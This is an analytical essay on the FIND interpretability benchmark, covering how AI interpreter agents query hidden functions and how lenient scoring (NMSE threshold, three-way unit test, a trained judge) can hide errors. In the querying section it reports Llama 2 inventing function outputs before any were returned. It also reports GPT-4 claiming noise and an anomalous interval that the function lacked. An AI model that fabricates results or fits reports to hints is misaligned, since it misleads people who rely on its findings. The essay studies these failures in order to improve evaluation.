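Pinning the backbone model to one version would help a function behave the same way for everyone who tests it. FIND already does much of this, since its published script specifies Vicuna 1.1 and sets the temperature to zero, so the model always chooses its most probable answer. Researchers can also download the weights, so no company can change the model without their knowledge. However, they have to run Vicuna on their own hardware, and small differences in software could still change the outputs. A stronger model would probably make fewer factual errors, but switching to one would change all 275 functions and make old and new scores hard to compare. Pinning also wouldn't correct the hiking neuron, which would keep making the same errors.

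A fixed lookup table would remove the need to run a language model. The builders could put 50,000 words through each of the 200 synthetic neurons once and store the 10 million results. The outputs would then never change, but the neurons would have to refuse any word or phrase outside the table. If the entries came from Vicuna, the table would include its mistakes, so people would still need to check them against the labels. Checking 10 million entries is too much work, but checking some of the relations would be easy. There are only about 200 countries, and a checked table of their capitals could have no errors and a distinct output for exceptions.

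The third option is to score a description by how well it predicts the function's measured responses rather than by whether it matches the label. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores labels for neurons in image models in roughly this way. An image generator makes pictures of the labelled concept, and the score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. Scores are rescaled so that the best candidate label gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

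The choice of measure matters a good deal, as the road-transport neuron shows. The table below uses 24 of the words for which Schwettmann and colleagues report outputs. The third column gives the average output for the words each description covers. The last column gives the correlation between the real outputs and the description's predictions, which are 1 for every word it covers and 0 for every other word.

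| Description | Words it covers | Average output | Correlation over all 24 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | car | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Cars, buses and motorcycles | car, bus, motorcycle | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Road vehicles | the same three, scooter, bicycle | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Ground transportation | the same five, train | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Transport | the same six, airplane, boat, helicopter, submarine | 0.40 | 0.59 |

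"Cars" is the best description by average output, even though it misses most of what the neuron responds to. Subtracting the average output for words the description doesn't cover only partly corrects this, since "cars, buses and motorcycles" then scores 0.92 and "road vehicles" only 0.76. SASC's confidence score is this kind of difference. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found that differences in mean activation and evaluations that use only highly activating inputs both fail basic sanity tests. Correlation over all the words puts "road vehicles" slightly ahead and gives partial credit to "ground transportation".

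Twenty-four words are too few for a real test, especially as GPT-4 chose many of them because it already suspected vehicles. A fair profile would need a broad sample of words, and a model would have to predict the output for each one from the description, which can be expensive. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used the correlation method of Bills and colleagues on every neuron of a language model, but limits on money and time restricted the analysis to one of the study's models. For FIND, a cheaper first step would be to score only the original labels this way and drop the neurons whose labels predict their behaviour badly.

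## Querying a hidden function

An interpreter in FIND exchanges text messages with a program. The interpreter ends each message with a command, and the program runs the hidden function on the inputs in that command and replies with the outputs. This continues until the interpreter writes its final description. Schwettmann and colleagues used this loop, without human involvement, to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

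The command, or call, consists of the word PYTHON, the name of the function's script and one or more inputs, so a single call can contain several queries. The prompts encourage testing and set no limit on queries. The interpreter chooses when to stop, and it tends to stop early. GPT-4 averaged 4.1 exchanges per function, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.1, and both versions of Llama 2 averaged 1.4.

Llama 2 often didn't run the function. In one printed example, where the hidden concept was journalism, it made up outputs (0.8 for "dog", 0.3 for "house") before the program had returned anything, then concluded from them that the function responded to physical objects. Schwettmann and colleagues tried several system prompts to prevent this. The best one repeatedly instructs the model to analyse only what the script returns, but invented outputs remained common.

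### Hints in the prompts

Each kind of function has its own prompt, which describes the inputs, mentions possible complications and lists what the final answer must contain.

| Kind of function | Complications the prompt mentions | Parts of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Noise, several operations combined, an interval where the function behaves differently | Description, domain, code |
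| String | Several operations combined | Description, code |
| Entity | More than one concept | Description |
| Relation | Inputs for which the usual rule fails | Description, domain |

In the "domain" part, the interpreter must state where the normal rule stops holding. For numeric functions, this means giving the bounds of any interval where the rule fails and describing what the function does there. The "code" part is a Python function that approximates the hidden one.

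The interpreter therefore has a hint about what kind of irregularity to look for, which no one studying a real neuron has. The hints don't apply to every function, though. Every numeric prompt mentions an unusual interval, but only 15% of the numeric functions have a corrupted range. Of the 75 relation functions, 50 have an exception, so an interpreter that always claimed there was one would be right two-thirds of the time.

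All four prompts also ask for a "good simple description" that explains most of the function's behaviour. This request works against the hints, because a description that leaves out an exception is simpler and still explains most of the behaviour.

### Three modes

Schwettmann and colleagues tested the models in three modes. As an automated interpretability agent, the interpreter starts with only the prompt and chooses every input. In the non-interactive mode, which imitates MILAN, it receives the outputs for ten fixed exemplars and must describe the function from those alone. In the third mode, it starts with the ten exemplars and can then run its own queries.

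The researchers used exemplars only for the entity and relation functions, where the agents did worse because they chose poor first words. Language models tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which give no information about a neuron for arachnids or the New York Times.

Two of the ten exemplars are related to the function and eight are distractors. For the climate neuron, the related pair might be "humidity" and "temperature". If both give high outputs and the other eight words give low ones, the concept could be climate, weather or things a sensor measures. An interpreter in the combined mode can query "glacier" and "voltage" to find out, but one in the non-interactive mode has to guess. An interpreter limited to the exemplars can also miss an exception completely. If the related exemplars for the capitals function are France and Egypt, their outputs contain no evidence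 that South America is missing.

Even the related exemplars sometimes fail to activate a weak neuron. The hiking neuron probably responds to only four in ten associated words, so there is a 36% chance that two chosen at random both fail to activate it. The interpreter then receives ten low outputs and has nothing to describe.

GPT-4 scored much higher on entity functions when it had exemplars. The related words come from lists written by people who knew the hidden concept. For a real neuron, a tool has to search for such inputs itself. Schwettmann and colleagues see this search as one of many tools that an agent could use. A later agent from the same group, described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, can search real datasets for the inputs that activate a component most strongly. It can also create and edit inputs, which matters for image networks because an interpreter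 that only writes text can't produce a new image itself.

### GPT-4 and the tanh function

Schwettmann and colleagues include two complete GPT-4 dialogues, both in agent mode. One is about the tanh function from the numeric set, which falls smoothly from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7 and has no noise or corruption.

GPT-4 began with five inputs: −129, −128, 0, 128 and 129. The function returned approximately 9.7 for the first three and 0.7 for the last two. These results ruled out a constant, a straight line and any function symmetric about zero. They also showed that the output drops somewhere between 0 and 128. The exact output at 0 was 9.69995, a sign that the function falls gradually from its upper level, but GPT-4 did not comment on it.

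In its second call, GPT-4 tested −110, −100, −50, 50, 100 and 110. The output was 9.7 for the negative inputs and 0.7 for the positive ones. Given the earlier result at 0, the drop had to lie between 0 and 50 if there was only one. GPT-4 overlooked that result and placed the drop between −50 and 50.

It then queried every whole number from −50 to 50, though it didn't need about half of them. The output was 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8. An S-shaped curve centred just below 6 fits all the data. A sudden jump would not have produced several values between 9.7 and 0.7, and a straight ramp would have fallen by the same amount at each step.

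GPT-4's final answer put the drop on the wrong side of zero. According to its description, the function returns 9.7 up to x = −6, decreases "non-linearly with some noise" between −6 and 0, and returns 0.7 above 0. Its code gives 0.7 at x = 0, where the very first call had returned 9.69995, and 0.7 at x = 5, where the third had returned 8.05. The only command available to GPT-4 ran existing scripts, so it had no direct way to run its own code. However, it could have worked out the value at 0 by hand and compared it with the first call. (The code is still close enough elsewhere to pass FIND's numeric test.)

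The answer also reports noise and an "unexpected behavior interval", neither of which the function has. GPT-4 reported noise even though it had queried −50 and 50 twice each and received the same output both times. The "unexpected behavior interval" is its name for the misplaced drop. The prompt mentions both noise and odd intervals, so GPT-4 was probably fitting its results to those hints.

### GPT-4 and the road-transport neuron

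The second dialogue went better. GPT-4 tested 25 words in four calls:

| Words in the call | Outputs | What the results ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house | 0.98 for "car", almost 0 for the rest | Animals, trees and buildings |
| love, hate, happiness, sadness, bicycle, airplane | 0.41 for "bicycle", almost 0 for the rest | Emotions, and also transport or machines in general, because of "airplane" |
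| train, bus, boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television | 0.98 for "bus", 0.13 for "train", almost 0 for the rest | Boats, travel on foot and household electronics |
| motorcycle, scooter, helicopter, submarine, spaceship | 0.95 for "motorcycle", 0.54 for "scooter", almost 0 for "helicopter" and "submarine" | Vehicles with four or more wheels only |

After the second call, GPT-4 wrote that the function responded to transportation, although "airplane" had scored 0.0014. The results of the third call separated land from water transportation, and GPT-4 narrowed its hypothesis to ground transportation. It presented the fourth call as a check on that hypothesis, with two words that should score high and three that should score low. Its final description was "ground transportation vehicles".

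The word "vehicles" in that answer is a guess. Every word that scored high named a vehicle, but GPT-4 never tested "highway", "traffic" or "driver", which relate to road transport but aren't vehicles. If those also score high, as the instruction to Vicuna implies, the description is too narrow.

GPT-4 hardly looked for a second concept, although the prompt mentioned the possibility and 60 of the 200 entity functions have one. Only about a dozen of the words it tested were unrelated to transport, and most of those named animals or emotions. A neuron for "road transport or chess" would probably have given much the same outputs. Since one call can test many words, GPT-4 could have checked more widely with a single call containing one typical word from each of a hundred unrelated fields.

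### The cost of finding a corrupted interval

A corrupted interval is the numeric functions' equivalent of a second concept. The calculations below, which are not from the paper, use simple arithmetic on its published parameters to show how hard the interval is to find.

Suppose that a corrupted interval has length L. The interpreter may query a range of 256 units, so a random query misses the interval with probability 1 − L/256. The probability that n random queries all miss it is

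(1 − L/256)ⁿ

Finite intervals in FIND are between 5 and 20 units long, with an average of 12.5.

| Length of the interval | Chance that 20 random queries all miss | Chance that 60 random queries all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 31% |
| 12.5 | 37% | 5% |
| 20 | 20% | 1% |
| Average over all lengths from 5 to 20 | 39% | 8% |

Evenly spaced queries do much better than random ones. If the interpreter queries every fifth integer from −128 to 127, its 52 queries will include at least one in every interval of 5 units or more. Random querying would need about 152 queries to find the shortest intervals with 95% probability. Once an evenly spaced query returns an abnormal value, the interpreter can locate each edge of the interval by repeatedly halving the gap to the nearest normal point. Six more queries per edge locate it to within 0.1.

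All 52 queries fit in one call. GPT-4 made 112 queries on the tanh function, more than twice that number, but none between −100 and −50 or between 50 and 100. It would have missed an interval of average length in 37.5% of the possible positions, so it needed to place its queries better rather than make more of them.

But even spacing can disguise a wave. On a grid with points 5 units apart, a wave that repeats every 5 units looks like a constant, and one that repeats every 5.9 units looks like it repeats about every 33. A short run of closely spaced queries reveals both waves, so an interpreter should add one to a grid that covers the whole range.

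Relation functions are harder to search systematically because words have no natural order. About 12 of the world's roughly 200 countries are in South America, so ten countries picked at random miss the continent slightly more than half the time. An interpreter that queries one country from each inhabited continent finds the exception in at most six queries, but only if the interpreter has guessed that the exception depends on geography. For the function that maps people's names to genders, the exceptions depend on the first letter, and names carefully chosen from every continent might include none that begins with T.

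### Repeated queries

When a function has observation noise, a single output can be misleading, so the numeric prompt allows the interpreter to query the same input repeatedly. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n outputs has a typical error of σ/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. With a standard deviation of 2, the typical error is 2 for one query, 1 for four queries and 0.5 for sixteen.

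Repeating every point of the 52-point grid sixteen times would take 832 queries, which is usually wasteful. If the interpreter already suspects that the function is a line, it can query many different inputs once each and fit a line to the results, and the random errors will largely cancel out. Repeating one or two inputs a few times is still useful because it shows whether there is noise and how large it is.

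Averaging leaves the mean of Poisson noise in the result, as the line 3x + 4 showed. An average of 3x + 7 is equally consistent with either a bias of 4 and a noise mean of 3 or a bias of 7 and a noise mean of zero, however many queries the interpreter makes. Uniform noise would cause the same problem if its range were not centred on zero. Schwettmann and colleagues name the noise distributions in the paper but do not give their parameters.

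The interpreter has to look at how the outputs vary to separate bias from noise. The variance of Poisson noise (the average squared distance from its mean) equals its mean. If repeated outputs at x = 10 average 37 and have a variance of 3, then noise accounts for 3 of the 37 and the clean value is 34. This works only if the interpreter has recognised the noise as Poisson. It also requires many repeats, since a variance estimate from 20 outputs is typically off by about 1. Taking the lowest output as the clean value is no more reliable, because 20 repeats have a 36% chance of never returning the clean value.

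### Membership and equivalence queries

Every query in FIND is a request for the function's output on a particular input, which corresponds to a *membership query* in learning theory. In an *equivalence query*, the learner instead submits a complete guess and receives either confirmation or a counterexample. Dana Angluin introduced the model of learning that combines the two, and used it in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) to study how a learner can identify a set of strings.

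In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) uses poker to illustrate the difference between membership and equivalence queries. The learner has to work out which hands beat which. In a membership query, the learner presents two specific hands, such as one with a pair of twos and one with a pair of jacks, and asks whether the first wins. In this case, the answer is no. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a rule, such as "the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value". This rule is wrong, so the learner receives two hands for which it fails, such as the twos against the jacks.

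A single counterexample can replace many membership queries. Consider a machine that accepts only one string of 20 binary digits, its password. A learner limited to membership queries has to try strings one at a time, and in the worst case it needs 1,048,575 attempts. A learner with equivalence queries can propose that the machine accepts nothing, and it will receive the password in reply because that is the only possible counterexample.

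Equivalence queries are not enough by themselves either. In *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, Angluin (1990) considers finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. A learner with both kinds of query can identify any such machine in a number of steps that grows moderately with the machine's size, but no method can guarantee this with only one kind. Equivalence queries alone fail because the counterexamples may each eliminate only a tiny share of the remaining possibilities.

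FIND offers only membership queries (or their equivalent for functions that return numbers or words). An interpreter can't submit the guess that the capitals function has no exceptions and get Peru back as a counterexample. This restriction is realistic, since nobody can confirm that a description of a real neuron is correct. It also means that small exceptions take many queries to find, although FIND's exceptions cover a far larger share of the possible inputs than a single password does. CodeARC, a later suite, does supply counterexamples.

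An interpreter can partly make up for the missing equivalence queries by testing its own guess. Angluin's 1988 paper describes a substitute in which the learner checks its hypothesis against random examples. If the hypothesis is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, it passes q random tests with probability (1 − ε)^q. This is the formula for missing a corrupted interval, with ε in place of L/256. Passing many tests therefore shows that the hypothesis is probably wrong on few inputs, but cannot rule out exceptions.

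Random testing is a weak check for synthetic neurons because most words give an output near 0, so even the description "responds to nothing" would be right for almost every word in a dictionary. A useful test needs plenty of words that the description predicts will score high, as well as words that fall just outside the description. GPT-4's fourth call on the road-transport neuron was a small test of this kind.

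Querying near boundaries matters for numeric functions too. GPT-4's code for the tanh function is wrong by more than 1 on only about 4% of the range, so it would pass 20 random tests 43% of the time. But three queries around the drop in the code's output, at −6, −3 and 0, would have revealed the error, because the hidden function returns 9.7 at all three points.

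## Scoring the descriptions

FIND scores an interpreter's final answer in two ways. If the answer includes code, the benchmark runs the code and the hidden function on the same inputs and compares the outputs. If the answer is in words, a language model judges how well the words fit examples of the function's behaviour. Numeric functions get only the code test, entity and relation functions get only the language test, and string functions get both.

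An interpreter's verbal description of a numeric function therefore doesn't affect its score. GPT-4 wrongly reported noise and an unusual interval in the tanh function, but this didn't lower its score because its code passed.

### The numeric pass mark

Schwettmann and colleagues compare numeric code with the hidden function using the *normalized mean-squared error* (NMSE):

NMSE = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

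Here f is the hidden function, g is the interpreter's code, and E is the average over inputs from −128 to 128. Perfect code has an NMSE of 0, and code that returns 0 for every input has an NMSE of 1. An answer succeeds if its NMSE is below 0.1.

The division puts functions with outputs of different sizes on the same scale. An error of 5 is serious if the outputs are around 10 but trivial if they are in the trillions. FIND then counts how many answers pass instead of averaging the NMSE values, which is sensible because one terrible answer could dominate an average. *FluxDisco* (2026), a paper on symbolic regression (the search for a formula that fits a set of data), warns that NMSE can grow very large when predictions are very inaccurate.

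Some leniency is reasonable because an interpreter has to estimate constants from a limited number of queries, but a threshold of 0.1 is very lenient. The errors are squared, so a typical error can be almost a third as large as a typical output. If the hidden function is 3x, the answer 3.9x has an NMSE of 0.09 and passes.

### What passes undetected

An average over the whole range can also hide a large error in one place. The arithmetic in this part applies the paper's formula to a few examples and is not from the paper itself.

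Suppose that the hidden function is 3x, except that it returns 0 between 40 and 50. This is almost exactly what FIND's domain corruption would do to the line, because the average of 3x over the range is 0. An interpreter that misses the interval answers 3x, which is wrong by 3x everywhere inside it. The integral of 9x² is 3x³, so:

- total squared error = 3(50³ − 40³) = 183,000
- total squared output = 3(128³ + 128³) − 183,000 = 12,399,912
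- NMSE = 183,000 / 12,399,912 ≈ 0.015

The answer passes easily. If the corrupted interval runs from 100 to 120, the total squared error is 2,184,000, the NMSE is about 0.21, and the answer fails. This interval is twice as long, but its position matters more, because the line's values are largest near the ends of the range. With a 10-unit interval from 100 to 110, the answer would still pass, with an NMSE of 0.086. Over the finite intervals that the generator can draw, an interpreter that answered 3x without noticing the interval would pass about 94% of the time.

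An answer with the same kind of mistake fails when the corruption applies outside the interval. If the function is 3x between 40 and 50 and 0 everywhere else, the answer "always 0" has an NMSE of 1. Both answers are wrong on the same 4% of the range, but here that 4% contains all of the function's non-zero output.

A constant added to a function can hide its whole shape. Take 3 sin(x) + 20, which oscillates between 17 and 23. The answer "always 20" misses the wave completely. Its average squared error is about 4.5, since the average of sin² is about one half, and the average squared output is about 404.5. The NMSE is 0.011. More generally, if a function has mean μ and standard deviation σ, answering with the mean gives

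NMSE = σ² / (σ² + μ²)

which is below 0.1 whenever the mean is more than three times the standard deviation, ignoring its sign. If the scale and bias are whole numbers drawn evenly from −30 to 30, as the appendix describes, a constant would pass for nearly a quarter of the sine waves.

GPT-4's code for the tanh function also passes. Its misplaced drop gives an average squared error of about 2.03, and the average squared output is about 49.2, so the NMSE is 0.041. The code would still have passed with a sudden drop 15 units away from the right place.

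Steep functions are the most extreme case. The composed function from the released dataset behaves like a multiple of x⁵ on each side of zero, so almost all of its squared output comes from the ends of the range. An answer that was correct below −100 and above 100 but returned 0 in between would be wrong on 78% of the inputs, yet its NMSE would be about 0.066.

Mishandling noise also barely affects the score, even though the numeric prompt warns about it. An interpreter that averages Poisson noise into the line 3x + 4 and reports 3x + 7 has an NMSE of about 0.0002.

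### Better measures for numeric code

One remedy is to divide the mean squared error by the variance of the hidden function's outputs, which is their average squared distance from their mean. An answer that always predicts the mean then scores exactly 1, however large the mean is. *FluxDisco* defines NMSE relative to this baseline, and *Beyond Equation Search* (2026), which tests systems that recover equations from data, also divides by the variance. The table below compares the two versions.

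| Hidden function | Answer | NMSE as FIND computes it | NMSE with the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x, but 0 from 40 to 50 | 3x | 0.015, passes | 0.015, passes |
| 3x, but 0 from 100 to 120 | 3x | 0.21, fails | 0.21, fails |
| 3 sin(x) + 20 | 20 | 0.011, passes | 1.0, fails |
| The tanh function | GPT-4's code | 0.041, passes | 0.101, narrowly fails |

The change catches the missing wave and, just barely, the misplaced drop. It doesn't help with the corrupted line, whose mean is already close to zero. Constant functions, which FIND includes, also need a special rule. Their variance is zero, and *Beyond Equation Search* notes that the measure is then undefined. For these functions, a benchmark could require the right constant within some tolerance.

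To catch the missed interval, the evaluators could score the corrupted region separately, since the ground-truth definition gives its location. An interpreter would then need to pass both on the whole range and on the corrupted region. Between 40 and 50, the answer 3x has an average squared error of 18,300. Dividing this by the variance of the whole function, about 48,400, gives 0.38, so the answer fails. Dividing by the average squared output inside the region would not work, because the true values there are almost zero and even tiny errors would produce enormous scores. Some missed intervals would still go undetected. If the line were corrupted from 0 to 10, for example, the answer 3x would score only 0.006 there, since its own values are close to zero.

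A lower pass mark is simpler. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) reports one of 0.001, 100 times lower than FIND's, for SRSD-Feynman, a test set for symbolic regression. NMSE is computed there so that passing means explaining more than 99.9% of the variance. All four answers in the table would fail at this mark with either formula. But 3.1x would also fail as an estimate of 3x, and the answer 3x would still pass for a line corrupted from 0 to 10, because its NMSE over the whole range is 0.0002.

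Researchers in equation discovery also use *accuracy-to-tolerance*, which is based on the relative error at each test point. In *LLM-SRBench* (2025), a benchmark of about 240 equations, an answer is accurate only if its largest relative error on the test points is within the tolerance. A single test point in a corrupted interval would therefore be enough to fail the interpreter's code, provided its relative error there exceeded the tolerance. *SR-Scientist* (2025) uses accuracy-to-tolerance as its main measure, having found it more robust than NMSE for combining results from many problems.

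The strict version can be too harsh where the true output crosses zero. An answer of 3x + 4.01 for 3x + 4 is almost perfect, but its relative error grows without limit near x = −4/3. That may be why later work relaxes the rule. *Beyond Equation Search*, following SR-Scientist, lets the worst 5% of points exceed the tolerance. *L2G-SR* (2026) discards the 5% of points with the largest relative errors and also excludes them from its NMSE.

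This allowance would be a poor choice for FIND. An interval of 10 units is 3.9% of the range from −128 to 128, so if a description missed it, all the resulting errors could be discarded. The 5% allowance covers intervals of up to 12.8 units, about half of the finite intervals that FIND draws. Equation discovery usually assumes that one formula holds everywhere, so a few bad points are probably numerical accidents, but in FIND they may belong to an exception that the interpreter was supposed to find.

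### String code

For string functions, Schwettmann and colleagues run the interpreter's code on ten test inputs and check whether each output exactly matches the hidden function's. They do not specify whether all ten must match for the function to count as solved.

Exact matching is much stricter than the numeric test. An interpreter can get the slope of a line wrong by 30% and pass, but code that returns "elppa" when the right answer is "elppb" gets no credit for that input. There is no natural measure of a small error in this case, because the outputs differ by only one letter but the code may have missed one of the function's two operations.

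The strictness only applies to behaviour that the test inputs trigger. Suppose a function replaces every j with a k, and one in ten words in the pool of test inputs contains a j. Ten random words would all lack a j 35% of the time, and code that returned its input unchanged would then match the function on all ten. As with a corrupted interval, the solution is to choose some inputs from the part of the domain where the function behaves unusually.

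### The unit test

In FIND's *unit test* for descriptions in words, the judge picks which of three examples best fits the description. One example comes from the hidden function, and the other two are distractors drawn at random from other functions of the same type. For string and relation functions, each example is an input and its output. For entity functions, it is only a word, so if the hidden concept is Greek mythology, the judge might choose between "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU".

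The judge does this for ten triplets per function, and the score is the share it gets right. A judge that learned nothing from the description would average one third. The paper's figures of example descriptions colour scores above 0.33 green to mark success, but a judge that guessed would get at least four out of ten right, and so score green, about 44% of the time. A single function's score is therefore weak evidence unless it is close to 0 or 1, though averages over hundreds of functions are much more stable.

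The unit test gives credit for partly correct descriptions. Consider a function that shifts the last letter of a word and then reverses it, turning "apple" into "flppa". An interpreter that noticed only the reversal would predict "elppa". If the other two options were the pairs "banana" and "BANANA" and "house" and "hpuse", the judge would still pick "apple" and "flppa", because only that pair looks reversed. The interpreter's code would fail exact matching on the same input. Schwettmann and colleagues report that string functions scored significantly higher on the unit test than on exact matching, and they attribute the difference to this leniency.

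FIND also argues that the unit test is more sensitive than other ways of comparing descriptions to small differences, such as the one between "transportation" and "road transportation". This is true if the distractors separate the two. With "car", "airplane" and "violin" as options, "road transportation" fits only "car", while "transportation" also fits "airplane". But FIND picks its distractors at random, and most of them have nothing to do with transport.

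By a rough calculation, the difference would seldom matter. Of the other 139 single concepts in FIND, about eight concern transport: transport, air transport, rail transport, aircraft, airports, spacecraft, cycling and sailing. If distractors come from single concepts, the chance that at least one of two is from this group is about 11%. In those triplets the judge would choose between two plausible words and be right about half the time. The description "transportation" would therefore score about 9.4 out of 10 on the road-transport neuron, only slightly less than a perfect description.

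*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses an imaginary "pet" neuron to show the same weakness in other measures. The neuron responds to the dogs and the cat in a set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. *Recall* is the share of the activating pictures that a description covers. *Precision* is the share of the covered pictures that activate the neuron. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of pictures that are both activating and covered, divided by the number that are at least one of the two.

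| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct description is "pet", recall gives the same score to "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives the same score to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Unlike recall and precision, IoU scores "pet" highest. Of the 18 measures the paper tests, five reliably score a correct description above both narrower and broader ones: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve.

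For entity functions, FIND's unit test works mostly like a measure of recall, because the right answer is always a word that should activate the neuron. Distractors penalize broad descriptions slightly, by an amount that depends on which words come up. Closely related distractors would increase the penalty, and FIND could take them from its existing list of concepts, which includes road, rail and air transport.

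Descriptions that are too narrow lose more points. Suppose an interpreter finds only one concept of a two-concept neuron, and half of the ten test words come from the other concept. The judge will recognise the five words from the concept it was given and have to guess on the other five, with a one-in-three chance of getting each right. The expected score is 5 + 5/3, or about 6.7 out of 10. This is a noticeable loss, but the interpreter still scores twice as much as random guessing would, despite missing half of what the neuron does.

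### Training the judge

Schwettmann and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B to judge the descriptions and released the result, *vicuna-evaluator*, for anyone to download. They rejected GPT-4 as a judge because of its cost and because OpenAI retires old versions, which would make scores impossible to reproduce.

GPT-4 was shown the code of every string, entity and relation function in FIND and wrote a description of each. These descriptions were used to build 30,000 training triplets, each with one real example and two distractors in random order, along with the position of the right answer. The examples were spread evenly over the three types of function.

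The researchers measured each judge's accuracy by giving it the true description of a function instead of an interpreter's attempt. A perfect judge would then pick the right example every time.

| Type of function | Vicuna-evaluator | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 0.956 | 0.900 | 0.680 | 0.345 |
| Entities | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.390 |
| Relations | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.888 | 0.400 |

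Training improved the model from near chance to better than GPT-4 on all three types. Its remaining errors limit the score an interpreter can get, so even a perfect set of string descriptions would average only about 0.956.

However, the judge was trained on the same functions that these accuracy figures cover. It had 10,000 training triplets per type, or about 10 for each string function, 50 for each entity function and 133 for each relation function, and its accuracy rises in the same order. This pattern doesn't prove memorisation, since GPT-4 also did worst on strings without any such training. But we can't tell from the figures how much of the judge's advantage over GPT-4 comes from being better at assessing descriptions and how much from having trained on these particular functions.

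The judge's training could also favour GPT-4, which wrote the descriptions used in that training and is one of the interpreters being scored. A judge trained on GPT-4's phrasing might interpret its answers slightly more accurately than equally good ones from Llama 2. Schwettmann and colleagues do not test for this. A third model could rewrite every interpreter's answers in the same style to show whether the gaps between the interpreters' scores changed.

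### Agreement with people

The researchers also compared vicuna-evaluator with human judges on 25 entity functions and 25 relation functions. The judges saw the same ten triplets per function. They were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three people did each task, for six cents apiece.

| | Entities, true description | Entities, GPT-4's description | Relations, true description | Relations, GPT-4's description |
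|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-evaluator | 0.992 | 0.660 | 1.00 | 0.715 |
| Human judges | 0.975 | 0.708 | 0.968 | 0.700 |

The averages are close. Schwettmann and colleagues also checked whether people and the model gave high and low scores to the same functions, using Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores rank the functions in the same order. The correlation was 0.904 for entities and 0.89 for relations. These values are imprecise because there were only 25 functions per type, but the lower end of a 95% confidence interval would be above 0.75 for both.

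This is good evidence that vicuna-evaluator does the unit test much as a person would. It is weaker evidence that the unit test measures the quality of a description, because the human judges saw the same three options and could miss the same errors. For example, a person who reads "transportation" and chooses between "car", "violin" and "Berlin" will also pick "car".

The comparison also leaves out string functions. The researchers thought that these might require special expertise or computational tools, whereas common knowledge is enough for words and facts. But strings make up 1,000 of the 1,275 functions that the judge scores, and the judge is least accurate on them. Working out "shift the last letter, then reverse" for ten words is tedious, but people could check at least a small sample using a program that applies the described rule.

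Paying people to judge all 275 entity and relation functions as well would cost about $500 for each interpreter tested, at six cents per task and three people per triplet. That is too much for a score that developers compute every day, but affordable as an occasional check on published results.

### Judging new functions

FIND's generator can produce as many new functions as a researcher wants, which would be useful if interpreters had already seen the published ones. It is unclear how well vicuna-evaluator would judge descriptions of the new functions, because its reported accuracy comes from functions in its training set and may overstate its accuracy on others.

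Research on other trained judges gives some reason for concern. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) tested four models trained to assess other language models' answers. Each did best on the format it was trained on, such as choosing between two answers or grading one, where it was comparable with GPT-4. GPT-4 was consistently better on other formats. All four models had been trained only on single-turn conversations, and they did much worse than GPT-4 on a multi-turn test.

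A new FIND function would be a smaller change than that. The task would still be to choose one of three examples, and a new composition of familiar string operations would resemble many that the judge has seen. A new concept or string operation would be a harder test. The simplest way to check whether the judge can handle new functions would be to train it again on, say, 80% of the functions and measure its accuracy on the rest. If it did as well on the unseen functions, researchers could use it on new ones with some confidence. Otherwise they would need to retrain it for each new set or use a general model that they can run themselves.

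Memorisation could also distort scores on the existing functions. A judge that has seen 50 triplets about road transport might recognise the neuron from a vague description and pick the word it remembers, giving the description a higher score than it deserves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, which three of FIND's authors co-wrote, found signs of a related problem in newer models. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explained components of known circuits, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one in the original research papers. Claude could list the components of one published circuit and their roles without running any experiments, and GPT-5 also showed signs of recalling that circuit.

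The same study tested whether its agent relied on evidence by replacing a growing share of the experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance fell substantially once the scrambled share passed 70%, so memory alone could not explain the agent's success. Researchers could test FIND's judge in a similar way by giving it blank descriptions, or descriptions of the wrong functions, and measuring how often it still picked the right example. With blank descriptions it should be right one third of the time, and a higher rate would mean it was using other clues.

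### Missed exceptions in relation functions

When a relation function has an exception, only two of the ten triplets test the exception, and the other eight test ordinary cases. For example, if a function returns a country's capital but returns "undefined" for countries in South America, the two triplets could use Peru and Argentina.

An interpreter that never found the exception would write "maps a country to its capital". The judge should get the eight ordinary triplets right. In the other two, the description fits none of the options, and a judge that guessed would be right a third of the time. The expected score is

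8 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 8.7 out of 10

The real figure is probably somewhat higher. The judge may choose the pair "Peru" and "undefined" because it begins with a country, which "ruby" and "red" does not. An interpreter that searched carefully and found the exception could gain at most 1.3 marks over one that stopped after France and Japan. The interpreter that searched also runs a greater risk of describing the boundary slightly wrongly, for instance by including Panama, though that error would matter only if a test example came from Panama.

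FIND's results fit this calculation. Schwettmann and colleagues report that interpreters almost always missed the exception and described corrupted functions much as they described intact ones. Yet descriptions of corrupted relation functions scored slightly higher than those of intact ones. A reader who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that interpreters handle exceptions well.

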